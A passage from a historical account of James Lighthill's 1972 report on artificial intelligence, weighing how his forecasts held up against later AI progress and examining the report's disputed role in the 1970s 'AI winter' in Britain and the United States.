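Lighthill's main forecast was that AI would split up as the work in categories A and C grew closer to engineering, psychology and neurobiology. By 1986 he could point to expert systems, programs that apply specialists' knowledge in a narrow field. One of the largest was XCON, which the computer manufacturer DEC used to configure its machines. Lam thought this kind of success supported Lighthill, but that he had been less right to doubt that AI was a single field. By 1997 vision, speech and robotics had their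 own methods and conferences but were still part of AI. Russell and Norvig's textbook, first published in 1995, covered all of them.

Neural networks later provided the kind of bridge Lighthill had found missing. He discussed them in category C, as models of nerve cells. Lam observed that by 1990 computer scientists were using simplified versions to recognise patterns, a category A task. In late 2026 one type of network, the transformer, handles text, images and speech, so the field's methods have more in common than they did in 1972.

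Lighthill also endorsed the view that nobody in the twentieth century would build a highly general system able to learn from a large store of knowledge. This was correct, as the first systems that clearly fit the description are the general-purpose language models of the 2020s. In training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word or part of a word in an enormous collection of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numerical weights to improve the predictions. Nobody has to write in the knowledge subject by subject, as Dendral's programmers did.

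Lighthill was also right about Winograd's methods. Lam found no sign in 1990 that anyone could apply them to a wider world, and no program in 1997 could converse sensibly about any subject a person chose. But Lighthill went further and wrote that the need for a large store of knowledge "could put such developments out of practical reach". Language models now converse about almost any subject. They avoid the combinatorial explosion because they do not search through combinations of stored facts. For a passage of a given length, doubling the number of weights in a standard model roughly doubles the arithmetic it does for each word.

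Translation was Lighthill's clearest mistake within the 25 years. He thought translation programs versatile enough to be commercially valuable had poor prospects, because they would need detailed knowledge of each text's subject. Lam reported in 1990 that several systems were on sale and that the European Commission was using one of them, Systran, for official documents. Systran relied on large dictionaries and very little AI. Its output needed editing, and it once translated "satellite channel" into French as "Manche de satellite", using the name of the English Channel. But customers were willing to pay for rough translations, which Lighthill had not allowed for. As of late 2026, general-purpose language models translate fluently without a separate program for each subject.

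Lighthill made no dated forecast about chess, but he recommended it as a test of whether to believe the optimists. McCarthy wrote that he would lose £250 if programs had not improved enough by 1978, and that he would be disappointed but not extremely surprised to lose. He lost the bet that year, when Levy beat Chess 4.7, a program from Northwestern University, by 3½ games to 1½.

In May 1997, at the end of Lighthill's 25 years, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½. Lighthill had observed in 1972 that computer manufacturers wanted a spectacular victory over a strong player to help sell their machines. Deep Blue also fitted his account of where the intelligence in chess programs came from, since chess experts had helped IBM's engineers design the formula that scored positions.

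Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, 200,000 times the speed of the slow computer in the earlier board-game example. With 30 legal moves at every turn, that extra speed allows fewer than four more turns of full search, or about seven with ideal pruning. The combinatorial explosion used up most of the gain, as Lighthill had said it would, but the few extra turns were enough to beat the champion. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero removed the human contribution to the scoring as well. It started with only the rules, learned by playing against itself, and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs.

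Lighthill came closest to a claim about the long run when he suggested that the brain's ability to organise itself "may actually be unattainable through ingenious software developments". The description of the 1973 debate puts his position more strongly, presenting him as very pessimistic about giving robots anything like human intelligence, even with the largest computers. Neither statement is limited to a period, so the time limit he set on his forecasts does not apply to them. The progress of the 2020s counts heavily against both.

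Mathematics provides the most striking evidence. In 1972 Lighthill saw the computer's successful role there as that of a fast and obedient "number-cruncher". The one notable exception by 1997 was a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, which in 1996 proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Lighthill had said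 of chess programs that "the intelligence contribution is human". Alpöge guided the approach to the proof, but is quoted as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

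## The report's part in the first AI winter

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and confidence in it fall sharply. The term dates from 1984, when the leading American researchers Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank used it on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. They adapted it from "nuclear winter", the long cold spell that some scientists expected to follow a nuclear war. They feared that the AI boom of the 1980s would end with pessimism spreading from researchers to the press, followed by severe funding cuts and the end of serious research. Later writers applied the term to the 1970s as well, and many blamed the Lighthill report for this "first" winter.

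In *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence*, Bundy (2019) gave the standard account that Lighthill's report led to drastic cuts in AI funding in Britain and across the world. Bundy came to Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971 and remembers the period vividly. Those memories are good evidence about Edinburgh but much weaker evidence about the rest of the world.

### What the Science Research Council did

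The published Lighthill report does not call for a virtual halt to AI research in Britain, although Daniel Crevier wrote in his 1993 history of AI that Lighthill called for one. In Chilton Computing's copy, Lighthill says he is not offering "detailed costed recommendations" and leaves decisions on projects to the SRC's boards and committees. He may have been blunter in his comments on British research, which the published version leaves out.

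The report still had clear implications for funding. Lighthill wrote that if categories A and C were the whole of AI, they would warrant "completely separate treatment in respect of research support". He also forecast that with continued failure, category B would lose its prestige and eventually some of its funding. The SRC, which received the report, was the organisation best placed to make that forecast come true, and Lighthill acknowledged that its decisions could strongly influence the British part of the field.

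The SRC went on to fund categories A and C separately but had no heading for B. A proposal to study problem solving in general, with no intended industrial use and no theory of the brain to test, fitted neither A nor C.

American researchers protested. Agar found a letter to Flowers, dated 16 May 1973, from Nils Nilsson and ten others at the Stanford Research Institute, Stanford University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Southern California. Charles Rosen, also of the Stanford Research Institute, wrote to Flowers two weeks later. In December a correspondent named Rutovitz offered the SRC a practical example of category B work, a "crawler" that the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California planned to send to Mars. Lighthill could have answered that a robot with a useful job belonged to category A by definition.

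It is hard to say how much money British AI lost, because the accounts cited here do not give grant totals for the years before and after 1973. Bushell says that funding for basic AI research "dried up quickly". Russell and Norvig write in their textbook that the government ended its support in all but two universities, while other accounts say the work continued at three, Edinburgh, Sussex and Essex. Edinburgh and Sussex are the most certain of these, since Edinburgh kept an AI department throughout and Longuet-Higgins worked on computer vision at Sussex after moving there in 1974.

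There is better evidence of a loss of confidence. Howe (2007), in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University*, says the report provoked a massive loss of confidence in AI that lasted a decade among the British academic establishment and, to a lesser extent, the American one. Howe was well placed to know, since he worked at Edinburgh at the time and led its AI department from 1977 to 1996. Chilton Computing makes the same judgement about Britain and adds that the funding body lost confidence too. But the two passages share so much wording that one probably derives from the other, so they should not count as independent evidence.

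### The quarrels at Edinburgh

Edinburgh's AI researchers were in trouble before Lighthill began his report. Michie had set up a small group in a flat in 1963, and the university made it part of a full department in 1966. Richard Gregory and Longuet-Higgins then came from Cambridge to join him. Michie wanted to find design principles for intelligent robots, while the other two wanted to use computers to develop theories of the mind. Howe says that disagreements over the aims of research harmed their collaboration from the start.

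Gregory left in 1970 for Bristol, where the Medical Research Council was funding a new laboratory for him. He had been handling many of the department's routine duties, and according to Bushell, deciding who should take them over caused friction, as did competition for computer time. The university turned the department into a School of Artificial Intelligence, gave each research group the status of a department and put a steering committee in charge, but the tensions continued. According to Howe, the SRC invited Lighthill to review the field because it had heard about the discord. If Howe is right, the quarrels helped cause the report as well as creating separate difficulties for Edinburgh.

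After the report appeared, the university held its own review under Professor Norman Feather. His committee reported in 1974 and recommended keeping AI research but reorganising it. The university replaced the school with a single Department of Artificial Intelligence under Bernard Meltzer, who worked on automated reasoning, and moved Michie's work into a separate Machine Intelligence Research Unit. Longuet-Higgins chose to leave for Sussex, and Bushell thinks his refusal to defend the department against Lighthill probably hastened his departure.

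Lighthill was pleased with the outcome. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, he claimed the changes following his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish" while Michie "moved to the sidelines". He said the atmosphere created by the report had allowed the university to make these arrangements. This account is plausible, since the university already had a reason to reorganise and the report made it easier to act, but it is also Lighthill's defence of his own report, written nine years later.

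The new department did well in some subjects. David Warren developed Edinburgh Prolog, a version of the programming language Prolog, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Bundy showed how a program could control its search for solutions to mathematical problems by reasoning about its own methods. Basic research of the kind that Sutherland had defended as category B therefore continued at Edinburgh.

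Robot building seems to have suffered more. By 1973 Edinburgh's robot, Freddy II, could pick parts out of a heap and assemble them into objects. But Howe doesn't list robotics among the subjects that dominated the department's research over the next decade, and he mentions it again only in his account of the 1980s.

### Why Lighthill and the SRC turned against category B

The cost of computers gave the SRC a motive to find fault with AI research, whatever its scientific merits. AI programs needed large machines. Edinburgh wanted an American one, and Bushell notes that both Edinburgh and Sussex were pressing for money to import them. Michie then used his reply to Lighthill to ask for still more spending on hardware.

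In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh says the SRC commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing funding from Michie's laboratory. Agar's archival study, which Haigh cites, shows that the SRC steered Lighthill, but not that it had already decided what to do.

Agar's main explanation is Lighthill's lifelong belief in research tied to practical problems. Lighthill held back his founding paper on aeroacoustics for sixteen months to rewrite it so that engine designers would understand it. He thought a good school of applied mathematics needed members in close contact with the places where people used its work. In 1982 he was still complaining about people who wanted AI to dabble in the neurosciences "at the expense of British industry".

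This explains why Lighthill liked A and C, which each served a neighbouring field, and distrusted the work in between. But Michie's research was closer to industry than this explanation seems to allow. In 1969 he and Howe had founded a company to sell POP-2, a programming language developed at Edinburgh for AI, which British firms and universities used for at least a decade. Agar raises this difficulty himself and asks whether Lighthill knew about the commercial work. Lighthill could have known and still reached the same verdict, because he treated AI's programming languages as by-products.

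In a 1982 passage that Agar quotes, the sociologist James Fleck says that the concentration of talent in AI, the "surfeit of publicity" and above all "the predominance of research over teaching" attracted hostility from university departments with heavy teaching loads. The reorganisation at Edinburgh fits this account. The old groups had taught only postgraduates, but the new department offered its first undergraduate course in 1974–75 as part of a commitment to closer ties with the rest of the faculty.

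Fleck's account helps explain why a short survey by an outsider could do so much damage. A field with more allies in other departments might have survived the same criticism more easily. Agar's and Fleck's explanations are compatible, since Agar's concerns Lighthill himself and Fleck's concerns the report's readers.

### The American cuts

The earliest American funding cut, to machine translation, followed a 1966 review that Lighthill later relied on, so in this case American criticism influenced the British report.

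The larger change came at the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), a branch of the US Defense Department. Haigh writes that in the 1960s ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, with most of the money going to MIT and Stanford. It chose well-connected groups without formal competition and did not require them to deliver anything specific. Because so much of the funding came from ARPA, a change in its policy could hurt all the leading AI groups.

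Congress forced such a change. In 1969 it passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the military from paying for research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. In 1973, according to Haigh, it explicitly applied this kind of restriction to ARPA by law. Congress feared, during the Vietnam War, that the military was gaining too much power over university research. The restriction covered every science that ARPA supported, and the first version became law before Flowers wrote to Lighthill.

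ARPA had its own complaints about AI. According to Crevier's history, in 1974 the agency cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year for research on understanding speech at Carnegie Mellon University. ARPA had hoped for a system that could obey a pilot's spoken commands, but got one that recognised words only in a particular order. Hans Moravec, then at Stanford, recalled people at ARPA saying that some researchers needed to be taught a lesson by having contracts of $2 million a year cut to almost nothing. This is hearsay, but it suggests that ARPA's experience with its contractors had led it to a view much like Lighthill's about promises and results.

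The letters of protest show that Americans knew about the report. ARPA may also have heard from Lighthill through the newsletter of an AI meeting on Loch Tay in Scotland, which reproduced a letter from him in June 1972. According to Agar, the meeting involved the two Edinburgh groups, a Soviet institute and four American organisations, including ARPA. But none of this connects a particular American cut to the report. Haigh considers it unclear whether an attack on one controversial British laboratory set off an international collapse in funding. The new laws and ARPA's own disappointments explain the American cuts well, so the report was at most a minor influence on them.

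### Whether there was a winter at all

Nilsson, who organised the protest letter or at least headed its list of signatures, later wrote a history of AI that describes "boomtimes" from about 1975. That description is hard to reconcile with a winter that supposedly lasted from 1974 to 1980.

Haigh argues that there was no first AI winter, citing membership figures from SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members when the Lighthill report appeared in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. It grew faster during the supposed winter, at roughly 23% a year, than before the report, at roughly 19% a year. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, by which time one in eleven of its members belonged to SIGART.

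Other evidence supports the same conclusion. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's main international conference in 1977. In Google's collection of English-language books, the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common through the 1970s, after stalling in the mid-1960s, which people usually remember as a golden age. Haigh suspects the idea of a winter reflects the experience of a few famous laboratories. They lost the most when ARPA tightened its rules, and their researchers were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs.

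These figures are strong evidence that interest in AI did not collapse, at least in the United States. They are weaker evidence about funding, because joining a society costs little compared with running a laboratory, and a field can gain members while its largest grants shrink. Books that mention artificial intelligence may also be critical of it. Haigh accepts that the elite sites may have suffered, so he is mainly arguing against generalizing from their troubles to the whole field.

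SIGART's numbers are also a poor guide to Britain, where one council's opinion mattered far more. Haigh thinks the story of a 1970s winter comes more from online summaries than from scholarly history, but Howe and Bundy, who both worked at Edinburgh in those years, use the term. It describes British basic research in the 1970s reasonably well, though for the United States it fits the late 1980s much better. In a later column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh writes that the real AI winter began when a government-funded bubble in expert systems burst, and that the slump lasted two decades.

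### The British recovery

Expert systems also revived AI in Britain. According to Howe, enough of them were doing practical work by the early 1980s to wear away the effect of the Lighthill report. In September 1982 the SRC, by then renamed the Science and Engineering Research Council, held a meeting to review research on "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Chilton Computing describes the meeting as the first attempt since the report to start a major activity in the field.

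A month later Needham and the Cambridge mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer completed a separate review of British AI for the council. They judged that Lighthill's report had been right for its day but that conditions had changed. They recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, as Agar records. Their support for Lighthill carries limited weight, because Needham had basically agreed with him in 1973 and both men were on the list of people whose views Lighthill had used.

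The large sums came from the Alvey programme, a £350 million effort in advanced information technology that began in 1983 and was funded jointly by government and industry. AI was one of several subjects it covered. Britain started the programme largely in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a national plan to build computers for AI. Edinburgh Prolog had strongly influenced the Japanese project, so research that had continued at Edinburgh after the Lighthill report indirectly helped restore AI funding in Britain.

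The Alvey programme funded joint projects between companies and universities. This was close to what Lighthill had recommended for category A, and he praised the programme. Edinburgh's AI department grew from 4 to 15 academic staff, and robotics became one of its four main research areas, with projects on automated assembly, unmanned vehicles and machine vision.
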